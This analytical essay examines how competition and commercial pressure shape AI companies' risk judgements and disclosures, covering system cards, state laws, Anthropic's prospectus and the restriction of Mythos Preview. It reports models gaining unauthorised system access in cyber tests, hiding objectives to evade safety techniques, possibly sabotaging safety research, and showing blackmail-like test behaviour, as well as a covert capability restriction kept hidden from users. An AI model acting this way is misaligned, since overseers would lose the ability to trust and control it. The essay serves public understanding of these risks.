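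The experiment also concerns choices rather than beliefs, since participants could read the risk off the screen and nobody asked them what they believed. It can show how people respond to a rival's conduct, but it doesn't fully test even the claim that racing makes people less careful, because every participant had a rival. Some might have chosen Unsafe just as often alone, since it paid more in each round.

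Laboratory work on motivated reasoning by Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, and by Ditto and Lopez, bears more directly on the claim about beliefs, although it involved no race. A direct test could give participants ambiguous evidence about a danger and pay them for accurate estimates of it, with half racing against a rival and half working alone. If the racers gave lower estimates, the race would have changed their beliefs as well as their choices.

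The two claims also call for different remedies. An outside evaluator can correct a risk estimate that a company has wrongly persuaded itself to believe. But unless the evaluator can also stop the release, it can do much less about a company that knows the risk and accepts it for fear of a rival.

### From a £2 prize to a frontier developer

The experiment's figures for unsafe play are weak evidence of how often companies would take similar risks. A participant could lose at most a few pounds in the race and had no colleagues, customers or regulators to answer to. A 90% chance of losing £2 may not deter someone who finds the risk exciting. Frontier developers could lose their whole business, and their staff may care deeply about the people a disaster would harm. But developers could also gain far more than the participants, so it is unclear whether larger stakes would make people more or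 less careful.

A more serious difference is that a player who fell behind in the game was safe from the setback. When the maximum risk was 90%, a player could do better by deliberately staying half a step behind. An AI catastrophe could hit every company and the public, in which case falling behind would offer no protection and the temptation to race would be stronger. The winner in the game also bore the whole loss from its own setback, whereas a company would bear only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. Both differences suggest that the game understates the incentive to take risks.

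Companies also have to estimate the risk themselves, from tests that may miss dangerous abilities, whereas the experiment's participants were shown the risk as a percentage. Estimating the risk leaves room for motivated reasoning, but uncertainty could also make a company more careful, as it did when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. The experiment therefore cannot show which of these effects is stronger.

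The tendency to match a rival's behaviour is more likely to carry over, since people do the same in many other repeated games. It can also promote safety. Participants were more likely to choose Safe after their rival had done so, and in the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a firm that credibly commits to a slower, safer course leads its competitors to slow down too. Both results weaken the case for competitor clauses that treat rivals' decisions as fixed. But participants saw their rival's choice after every round, while AI companies can see little of one another's internal safety work.

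### When competition makes products safer

Competition can improve safety when buyers can tell which product is safer and are the ones harmed when it fails. Suppose each failure costs a business $1,000, and one supplier's AI fails in 1% of jobs while another's fails in 3%. A well-informed buyer would pay up to $20 more per job for the safer one, so both suppliers have a reason to reduce failures.

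*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a similar market, in which several firms build products on one provider's language model and bear the cost when it goes wrong. For example, a travel agency's chatbot might give a customer bad legal advice about a cancellation. A firm that invests in safety lowers its own costs and can take sales from its rivals. Because each firm ignores the profits its rivals lose, competing firms generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

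The provider, which is in a position like OpenAI's or Anthropic's, may spend too little on safety. Its safety work benefits all the firms that use its model, but it recovers only part of that benefit through their fees. Tsoy's analysis covers only lower-impact errors and expressly excludes catastrophic risks.

Catastrophic risks meet few of the conditions that make this kind of competition work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. A buyer whose chatbot works well may never learn that the same model could help someone make a pathogen, and would bear only a tiny share of the harm if that happened. Warning signs such as the break-ins by OpenAI's models in July 2026 strengthen the incentive to invest in safety, because outsiders can see the failure and know whose models were responsible.

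Competition can also make companies wait, because each would like another to go first. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that can launch a possibly unsafe technology now or test it further and launch later. The first to launch gains a larger share of the market, but its launch also shows its rival whether the technology is safe. At fairly low levels of risk, both may launch too early for fear of losing that larger share. At higher levels, each may hold back, hoping to learn from the other's launch. Waiting to learn from a rival works best when the firms' technologies are similar and their own tests are imprecise. At still higher levels of risk, neither would launch early even if they decided together.

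Waiting for a rival in this way can reduce the firms' profits, but it may benefit the public if a failure would do great harm. But Choi and colleagues assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe technology and prevent any further damage. That assumption is realistic for a faulty chatbot, but not for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control.

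## What companies disclose to the public and to investors

An AI company decides what to include in most of the documents it publishes about risk, and when to publish them. Its need to sell products or shares can therefore affect what outsiders learn, even if its staff have judged the risk correctly.

### Late and missing system cards

People can misuse a model from the day a company releases it. If the system card appears weeks later, outsiders cannot judge the risk in the meantime. In 2025 OpenAI, Google and xAI all released important models without a system card.

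OpenAI launched Deep Research, an AI agent that writes reports from web sources, on February 2, 2025. The agent ran on o3, a model OpenAI had not yet released separately. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) note in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* that OpenAI at first described the model only as "medium" risk and promised a system card later. OpenAI published the card on February 25.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25 and published a model card, its name for the same kind of document, three weeks later. The company said that the release was experimental and that it would publish the card when the model became generally available. But within days anyone could use the experimental version for free. The first card also gave little detail, and TechCrunch reported that it did not mention Google's safety framework.

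OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was not a frontier model and so would not get one. xAI released Grok 4 on July 9 and published its model card about six weeks later, after safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had criticised the omission. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to xAI, said the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, but he gave no results.

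OpenAI had the best excuse, because GPT-4.1 probably added little to the risk of misuse. It was less capable than o3, which received a full card two days after GPT-4.1 came out. Google's reason was weaker, because calling a model experimental does not reduce the number of people who can misuse it. None of these cases shows that a company hid a dangerous result. A late card may mean that staff had finished the tests but not the write-up, or that they had not finished the tests, and outsiders could not tell which.

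A company can publish a model's card on time even if no one independent has checked the model. In September 2026 the Financial Times reported that AISI had not received access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* mentions this while describing how Anthropic was promoting its safety measures before its share sale. A British government spokesperson said that AISI continued to work closely with the company.

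### Why readers need results from before and after safeguards

A system card can also mislead readers if it reports only tests run before the company adds safeguards, or only tests run after. Tests without safeguards show how bad things could get if someone jailbreaks the model or steals its weights, while tests with safeguards show whether the safeguards work in normal use.

Bowen and colleagues demonstrated the difference on four models from 2024. They first measured each model's knowledge with weapons-related chemistry questions that were harmless enough for the models to answer. They then rewrote the questions as requests from someone trying to build a chemical weapon, and counted how often each model complied.

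| Model | Correct answers to the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| OpenAI's GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

From the first column alone, o1 and GPT-4o seem equally dangerous, although GPT-4o complied far more often. The second column alone would make o1 seem as safe as Gemini 1.5 Pro, even though someone who got past o1's safeguards would have access to a model that knew much more chemistry.

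This can hide a large difference between models. Suppose one model can correctly answer 75% of dangerous questions and another 45%, and each complies with 10% of requests. If compliance does not depend on whether the model knows the answer, users get correct answers to 7.5% of requests from the first model and 4.5% from the second, a gap of 3 percentage points. If a jailbreak raises both models' compliance to 90%, the figures become 67.5% and 40.5%, a gap of 27 points.

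The four-model comparison was only a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to versions of the models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry questions as a substitute. Knowing the answers to multiple-choice questions also falls far short of being able to help someone make a weapon.

Few companies at the time reported test results both with and without safeguards. OpenAI did so for o1. Anthropic reported what versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused requests could do, but not how well the safeguards on the public versions worked. For Gemini 1.5, Google reported only results with safeguards. Meta wrote of Llama 3.1 that it had "not detected a meaningful uplift" for malicious users, but gave little detail, and DeepSeek reported no safety tests for R1. The gaps in Meta's and DeepSeek's reporting mattered more because both companies released their models' weights.

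### What California and New York require

California's Senate Bill 53 has required some disclosure since January 2026. A frontier developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a report on each new frontier model by the time the model is released. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, give their results and state how far outside evaluators took part. The company must also regularly send the state a summary, which the public may never see, of the risks from models that its own staff use.

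These rules would have changed some of the cases from 2025. A company that the law covers cannot wait six weeks, as xAI did. Calling a release experimental would probably not exempt it, because the law defines deployment as making a model available to others, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. OpenAI's explanation for GPT-4.1 might still work, but the company's opinion would not decide whether the model is a frontier model, because the law defines one as a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations.

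New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue to publish a safety framework. They must report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California generally allows 15 days but requires a report within 24 hours if there is imminent danger of death or serious injury.

California's law leaves companies a good deal of choice over what they disclose. It does not require results from both before and after safeguards are applied, and it lets a company redact trade secrets and details that could endanger the public. The company must explain these redactions and keep the full version for five years. The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that are reasonable in the circumstances. Staff who have persuaded themselves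 that a risk is low could therefore legally publish a low estimate, provided it was reasonable.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, about as much as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's limit is also $1 million for a first violation. A breach may hurt a company more through bad publicity, or through lawsuits that cite it, than through fines.

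### Anthropic's 93 pages of risk factors

Investors have much stronger legal protection against misleading statements than the public does, so Anthropic had to take more care over the prospectus it filed on October 26, 2026 than over a system card. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* that 93 of the prospectus's 335 pages list risk factors, which are things that could harm the company and so the value of its shares.

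ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's one long sentence on existential risk in full. In it, Anthropic writes that people inside and outside the company have raised concerns that sufficiently advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. It considers this more likely if someone misuses or weaponises the systems, or lets them act with a high degree of autonomy.

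Anthropic also warns about using its own models, which write a growing share of its code and do some of its research, including safety research. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes its warning that a misaligned model could undermine that work or plant weaknesses in the training of later models. *Anthropic’s IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026) quotes a related warning that flaws could pass from one version of Claude to the next, "compounding across successive versions" in ways that are hard to detect.

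Anthropic also tells investors that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for example by hiding their objectives. It warns that its ability to measure how well aligned the models are "may decline as a result". It adds that a catastrophe could be too large for any one insurer, and perhaps the whole insurance industry, to cover.

Some disclosures concern past incidents. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, reports that four of Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. One used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and opened someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their tasks or tried to escape oversight.

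A prospectus treats all these dangers as costs to the business. Anthropic, for example, warns that an accident with any company's frontier model could damage the industry's reputation and bring new regulation, even if Claude had no part in it. Chakravorti, a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* (2026) that the filing does not account for the harm AI could do to everyone else. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and the cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company must also weigh the interests of people its conduct materially affects. Chakravorti proposes a second document, a "Public Risk Statement", for those people.

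The proposal would fill a gap, although Anthropic's risk reports already cover part of it. Chakravorti also runs a register of AI harms that he wants companies to draw on. The harms he cites, such as those caused by a faulty fraud algorithm in the Netherlands, are real but far from catastrophic.

### How securities law shapes the warnings

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought shares in a public offering can sue if the registration statement was false or left out an important fact that it should have included. The company is liable even for an honest mistake. Its directors, the executives who signed the document and the banks that sold the shares can defend themselves by showing that they investigated with reasonable care. The securities regulator does not vouch for the contents, so the threat of a lawsuit is a major reason for companies to be accurate.

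Buyers can recover at most the offer price. Anthropic sold $81.3 billion of shares, so one omission could in theory cost it that much. Suppose its lawyers think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that, if Anthropic leaves out a particular warning, the shares will lose half their offer price and buyers will win a lawsuit over the omission. The expected cost of omitting the warning is then about $41 million. Adding it costs almost nothing unless it frightens buyers. If it lowered the offer price by 0.1%, Anthropic would lose about $81 million, and omitting the warning would be cheaper.

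Companies therefore have a reason to mention every danger in words that do not lower their share price, and a long list of hedged warnings lets them do this. In the example, the lawyers would make the same choice whether executives put the risk of extinction at one in ten or one in ten thousand, as long as a court might think investors should have been told about it.

Warnings in a prospectus also help protect a company if its forecasts fail, because American courts may dismiss a lawsuit over a forecast that was accompanied by specific cautions. Congress has written a stronger protection into law, but it does not cover a company's first sale of shares to the public, so Anthropic had to rely on the courts' version. Regulators try to limit the length of risk factor sections by discouraging generic risks and requiring a short summary if the section exceeds 15 pages, but companies still write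 far longer ones.

A company can also be sued for describing something as only a possibility after it has happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a lawsuit against Google's parent, Alphabet, partly because Alphabet had referred investors to earlier warnings about security flaws without disclosing one it had already found. Anthropic has a strong reason to avoid this mistake, and it writes that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Its accounts of past incidents are better evidence than its warnings about the future, because investors can check them and an inaccurate account could be expensive.

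The same law can discourage frankness elsewhere. Chakravorti points out that Anthropic warns investors that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". If an accident occurred, victims' lawyers could quote a risk report that rated the danger high, and shareholders could quote one that rated it low. A vague report would give both groups less to use against the company.

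### Whether the prospectus plays the danger down

Most of the press thought the warnings were extreme. Mills called them the wildest risk factors in the history of share offerings, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Warns of “Catastrophic or Existential Risks To Humanity” Ahead of IPO* (2026) described the list as unusually exhaustive. But Jay Ritter, a University of Florida professor who studies share offerings, told CBS News that companies commonly disclose long lists of risks before they go public (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).

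Mowshowitz concluded nearly the opposite of what the press did. In his reading, Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, treats misalignment mostly as an ordinary engineering problem, and plays the danger down "quite a lot". He thinks the company wants credit for a great mission while sounding as much like a normal business as possible.

The wording of the main sentence supports Mowshowitz. In it, Anthropic says that people have raised concerns about extinction, not that the company itself believes AI could cause it. The concerns are about "sufficiently advanced AI systems", not Claude, and apply only if the safeguards are inadequate. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) makes a similar point against campaigners who treat the sentence as a confession. By contrast, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic,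 wrote in September that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people (The State of AI).

Mowshowitz's reading fits the rest of the section less well. Anthropic tells investors directly in the prospectus that its most capable models "have demonstrated" abilities that could meaningfully help people trying to make chemical or biological weapons. In February, Karnofsky had said that the company still lacked compelling evidence of a high risk from such weapons. The two statements are compatible, since a model may have useful knowledge without making an attack much more likely, but the prospectus statement is more alarming. The company also discloses its models' break-ins and, in tests, behaviour that resembled blackmail.

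Anthropic is fairly blunt about misuse and past incidents, and most guarded about extinction. Securities law partly explains the difference, because the company can document misuse and past incidents, and a court could ask why it had omitted them. Commercial pressure may also contribute. Investors are used to companies whose products can help criminals, but it is harder to sell them shares in a company that thinks its industry might kill everyone.

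### What Anthropic tells other audiences

The prospectus gives no probability of catastrophe, and the law does not require one, but Anthropic's staff have given several. Dario Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, as Nolan notes, and Hubinger personally estimated a chance of more than 10% that it causes extinction within a decade (Franzen, 2026, *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*). In its February 2026 risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, however, Anthropic called the risk that the model would sabotage important work "very low but not negligible".

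The risk report covers sabotage by one existing model, while Amodei and Hubinger were speaking about all AI, including future systems from any developer. Someone can therefore consistently think that this year's model has less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe and that AI as a whole has a one-in-ten chance. The prospectus gives investors neither estimate.

Amodei has also been less direct in some interviews. Nate Soares, a long-standing critic of the attempt to build superintelligence, describes one in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026, under the pen name So8res). In a television interview in September, Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject, and the closest he came to an answer was that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Most viewers would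 not have guessed a figure of 10% to 25% from that answer, though some people may consider such a chance low.

Two admissions in the prospectus also affect how far readers can rely on the risk reports. Anthropic relies partly on alignment tests to judge that a model is unlikely to sabotage work. If its ability to measure alignment declines, a later rating of "very low" will be less certain than the same rating was in February, even if the test results look just as good. Anthropic also tells investors that it "may not identify a significant acceleration" in its development until afterwards, according to Carpenter. Staff must recognise such an acceleration to apply the company's threshold for automated AI research, so the company might pass the threshold without knowing it.

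The prospectus presents the same research as a source of profit. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to build better AI, and says the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns on AI safety, complained that Anthropic's leaders warn the public about this kind of self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a competitive advantage (DMNews). It could well be both a danger and an advantage, but an officer deciding whether Anthropic has crossed its most demanding threshold would also be deciding whether the business plan has succeeded, and success could require delays.

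Anthropic's descriptions of its willingness to lose revenue also vary by audience. In its prospectus, Anthropic says that it may delay, restrict or withhold a model if tests show that the model needs more work, and that this could hurt its competitive position (EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026)). This wording doesn't commit Anthropic to a delay. Its safety policy does require delays, but only for highly capable models, and only if Anthropic is clearly ahead or all its close rivals are careful.

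Amodei made a much broader promise when he rang the Nasdaq opening bell on November 19. He said Anthropic would pace its work, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems were safe, and would not give in to business pressure. Taken literally, this would require Anthropic to wait even if a careless rival were about to overtake it, which the policy does not require. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone, although it would bring in outside evaluators regardless of what other companies did. If the policy and the speech conflict, the policy is the better guide to what the company will do, because staff must follow it and California's law requires Anthropic to comply with its published framework.

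### How investors responded

Investors bought Anthropic's shares despite the warnings, and the price rose from $83 at the offering to $97.17 at the close of the first day. Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to Amodei after the filing that the risks called for more scrutiny before they became "intertwined with the public capital markets".

Investors could take the danger seriously and still pay the high price. Shareholders can lose no more than they paid, whether the company goes bankrupt or humanity dies out. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years, spread evenly, is about a 1% chance each year of losing everything. An investor hoping for large profits from a fast-growing company might accept the same risk of an ordinary business failure. Refusing to buy Anthropic's shares would not protect investors' money from extinction either, because cash and government bonds would also become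 worthless. Share prices are therefore a poor measure of extinction risk, which is the risk that matters most to the public.

### Other companies' prospectuses

SpaceX, which owns xAI, listed its risk factors in 38 of more than 250 pages, according to Ortutay. That is about 15% of the document, compared with 28% for Anthropic, although SpaceX had to cover rockets and satellites as well as AI. The shorter list does not prove that SpaceX's executives worry less, since Elon Musk has warned about AI for years and the company's lawyers may have preferred a shorter text. However, Anthropic's staff had put so many warnings on record that omitting the subject would have been unusually risky for the company.

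Word counts are no better a measure of concern. Mills reports 69,800 words of risk factors for Anthropic and 15,600 for Meta, which went public in 2012. But the quantum computing company Quantinuum, which few people consider a threat to humanity, wrote 50,400.

OpenAI's prospectus will allow a closer comparison with Anthropic's, since the two companies sell similar products and face similar dangers. Lawyers were already working on OpenAI's listing in September 2026, according to Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026). They can borrow Anthropic's language, as lawyers often do with earlier filings, and Law360 expected the warning to set the stage for other AI share sales (*Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*). If OpenAI uses a similar sentence about existential risk, readers will therefore learn little about what its executives believe. They would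 learn more from a statement that the law does not require and that could lower the share price, such as a probability of catastrophe or a firm promise to give up revenue for safety.

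## Whether companies have reasons to overstate the danger

Critics often say that AI companies exaggerate the danger because alarm is good for business. Mowshowitz found the opposite fault in Anthropic's prospectus.

### How alarm could pay

The simplest charge is that warnings work as advertising. If a company says a model is too dangerous to release, customers may conclude that it is also very good at ordinary work. Naureckas (2026), writing for the media watchdog FAIR, takes up an argument by Brian Phillips of The Ringer that the AI industry has exaggerated its products' destructive potential from the beginning. The linguist Emily Bender told the BBC that such warnings were part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power", as UW Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) reports.

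Quanta Magazine (2026) cites GPT-4's system card, in which OpenAI described how the model had persuaded a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep bots out. OpenAI did not mention that people had prompted the model and intervened along the way, so GPT-4 seemed more independent than it was. Quanta suggests that companies volunteer such stories because they are "the best advertising money can't buy". The omission made the model look more alarming, but it could have been careless summarising.

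Warnings can also support rules that hurt competitors. *Selling You The End Of The World* (Bode) argues that AI companies want regulation that makes life harder for smaller and foreign rivals, and that talk of doomsday helps justify their valuations before they sell shares. On November 17, 2026, two days before Anthropic's shares began trading, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) pointed out that the big American labs were warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models were weakening their commercial advantage. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times had made a similar charge in September, after Amodei called for leading labs to slow down and Musk and Altman agreed. Its article *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) concludes that the real motive was to keep control of the market, since the same companies were still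 buying computing power and preparing share sales.

The timing fits the accusation that companies overstate the danger, but cheap open-weight models would also worry a company that cared only about safety. Hall notes in *China’s open AI models are testing America’s approach to AI safety* that the popularity of these models shows the limits of safeguards that depend on the developer. The laws passed so far also fit the accusation poorly, because the main disclosure duties in California and New York exempt small developers. A rule requiring every developer to monitor its users would fit it better, because developers cannot monitor how people use models on their own computers.

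Opponents of such rules have commercial interests too. In July 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 20 other companies warned against "premature restrictions" on open-weight models (Su, 2026). Nvidia sells chips to the people who run these models, and Meta has released several of them. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had earlier accused Amodei of wanting to control the industry. Amodei denied this in an interview (Fortune, 2025).

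Warning of danger may help companies most with recruitment. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* argues that Anthropic can offer researchers the chance to build an enormously powerful technology and to be the people careful enough to handle it. OpenAI, which was more divided about its purpose, lost many of its staff to Anthropic. The newsletter calls the fit between Anthropic's safety policies and its business "the most beautiful coincidence in the world", but accepts that the company sincerely believes in those policies. The same pitch may appeal to investors. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, found that within one fortnight in June both companies published warnings, launched stronger models and filed confidentially to go public.

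Stratechery's best example is a restriction in Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released that month. Anthropic disclosed in the model's system card that it had made the model less effective at helping people develop frontier language models, and that users would not see when this happened. It said it did not want to speed up developers who might lack comparable safeguards, and estimated that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But the restriction also gave Anthropic's rivals worse help than its other customers. After criticism, Anthropic changed the model so that it openly passes such requests to a weaker one. The stated reason may well have been sincere, but outsiders could not tell from the restriction alone.

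### What warnings cost

Whether or not a company is sincere, its warning is stronger evidence of danger if a false warning would lose it money. Suppose a listener thinks a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous, and that the company would warn about a dangerous model 90% of the time. If warnings are so profitable that the company would also warn about half of its harmless models, a warning raises the listener's estimate only to 44%. If false warnings are expensive and the company would warn about only 10% of its harmless models, the estimate rises to 79%.

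A company can lose customers by warning about its own product, while general warnings about future AI do it little commercial harm. Anthropic began to require 30-day retention of customers' data on its most capable models to detect misuse, and admitted in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this "carries real costs for us with customers". Many users also complained that the safeguards blocked harmless requests. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's Latest AIs Are Making Customers Uneasy*, described customers' unease in May. But any lost sales were small compared with the company's rapid growth.

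The political consequences were more dramatic. On June 12, three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5 and the restricted Mythos 5, the US government ordered it to cut off all foreign nationals from both models. Anthropic could comply only by disabling both for everyone. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5. It replied that the method had exposed only minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic later restored access, but for a time it had to persuade the government that a model it had described as risky was safe enough to sell, and its own warnings probably made that harder.

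Anthropic's other dispute with the government is weaker evidence about whether warnings hurt a company. Officials had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after it refused to let the military use Claude without limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that by late April the White House was looking for a way around that label so that agencies could use Anthropic's new hacking model. A model's reputation for dangerous ability can evidently make a government want to use it, even if the government also fears it.

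Legal exposure could also discourage companies from issuing warnings, since victims' lawyers could quote those warnings in court. This risk grows with the harm a company's models do, so a company that privately thought its model harmless would have little reason to fear such a lawsuit. Legal exposure therefore discourages honest warnings more than false ones.

### The restriction of Claude Mythos Preview

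Anthropic accepted some of these costs with Claude Mythos Preview. It announced the model on April 7, 2026, but limited access to about 50 organisations so that they could find and fix flaws in important software, under a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic said it would need safeguards that could block the model's most dangerous outputs before widening access. The software developer Simon Willison thought the risk credible and the delay reasonable. Marcus, in *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?*, quotes a sceptic who suspected hype because outsiders could not evaluate the model themselves. Wiblin, in *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, put the odds at 50/50 after critics called his own coverage too alarmist.

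Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence two months later. It distinguished finding a flaw in software from developing an exploit, which is a way to use the flaw to break in. An attacker needs both skills, and Anthropic had claimed a leap in both.

The leap in exploits was real. Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview about 7 months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Some sceptics had thought the two models equally capable, either because they relied on tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview or because they used benchmarks on which both scored close to the maximum.

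Epoch AI could not tell how much better Mythos Preview was than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for the search, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much money. The start-up AISLE claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic had used to demonstrate Mythos Preview's abilities. In curl, a heavily audited code library that earlier AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

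Mozilla, however, rated the model on par with an elite security researcher. Epoch AI thought the model's main practical advantage was that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious, which saves defenders time.

Anthropic may therefore have overstated half of its claim, but this only slightly weakens the case for caution. If earlier models could already find flaws cheaply, attackers were mostly held back by the difficulty of exploiting them. Mythos Preview was clearly better at exploiting flaws. Epoch AI concluded that the model's abilities were not just "hype", and that companies would have to patch their software much faster if everyone had access to these abilities.

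### Whether Anthropic also lacked the computing power

Even if the danger was real, Anthropic may have had other reasons for restricting the model. If it had too few chips to sell the model widely, withholding it cost the company very little revenue, so the decision is weaker evidence that Anthropic is willing to give up revenue for safety.

Anthropic's own words support this suspicion. In a draft blog post accidentally made public before the launch, the company called Mythos "very expensive" to serve and said the model would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* quotes the draft and reports that the company's servers were already failing to keep up with demand. In late April, Fortune (2026) described outages and caps on use at peak hours.

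Government officials also questioned whether Anthropic had enough computing power to widen access to Mythos. When Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, the White House objected, citing both security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports that David Sacks, who advised the White House on AI, believed Anthropic had less capacity than its competitors. An Anthropic spokesperson said that "Compute is not a constraint", according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). The spokesperson was referring to an expansion to about 120 organisations, so Anthropic could have had enough chips for them and still far too few for the public.

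In June, the obstacles to a general release disappeared at almost the same time. On June 2, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had not yet developed the safeguards it needed. On June 9, it released Fable 5, a model of the same class, and said its safeguards were robust enough. Dianne Penn, its head of product management, told Fortune (2026) that the release was "very much due to" confidence in them. Yet the price had also fallen by more than half, and Anthropic limited the model's availability in its subscription plans until it had more capacity.

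The two statements about safeguards are hard to reconcile, since Anthropic says testers had worked on Fable 5's safeguards for weeks before the launch. The most likely explanation is that the company wanted safeguards that were both strong and precise, and settled for strong ones. Fable 5 passed most requests about biology and chemistry, including harmless ones, to a weaker model. Anthropic said it had accepted this to release the model sooner, so it was probably also under some pressure to launch.

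Outsiders can compare what each motive would lead a company to do.

| Question | If the problem was a lack of chips | If the problem was misuse | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets early access? | Customers who will pay most | Trusted defenders of important software | Chose vetted defenders |
| When does general access begin? | When the model is cheaper to serve | When safeguards are ready | Released it when both had happened |
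| What happens to a version with fewer safeguards? | Goes on general sale too, since it costs about the same to serve | Stays restricted | Kept it restricted |

The last row is the most informative. Anthropic put Fable 5 on general sale but offered Mythos 5, the same underlying model without some of the safeguards, only to approved users. A shortage of chips cannot explain this difference, because the two versions share a model and launched at the same price. The choice of early partners also suggests that misuse mattered in April, because a company that only wanted to limit demand could have raised the price.

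Concern about misuse was therefore probably a genuine reason to withhold the model, and the chip shortage meant that Anthropic lost fewer sales by doing so. Being months ahead of its rivals would also have limited the lost sales, since customers could not buy an equally strong hacking model elsewhere. An outside evaluator could learn more from dated internal records of how many customers Anthropic could have served in April and when the safeguards passed their tests. A company that withheld a model while it had idle chips and a close rival would give clearer evidence that concern about misuse drove the decision.

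### Whether abundant computing power distorts judgement

Staff might also overstate the danger in good faith. Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI don't personally pay for the computing power they use, so they may see a model do something remarkable at a cost few customers would accept, and expect it to change the world sooner than it will.

Parekh (2026), in *AI*, compares AI use inside a developer with use by customers. One research run at Anthropic used 31 million tokens in about 36 hours, which would cost roughly $1,250 at November's top list price. A customer who used all of a $200 monthly plan would get about 3 million tokens in the same time, and a typical subscriber uses far less. Parekh was responding to an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at the two companies no longer thought their most capable internal models could be safely released, and he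 wrote that such people "live in the future".

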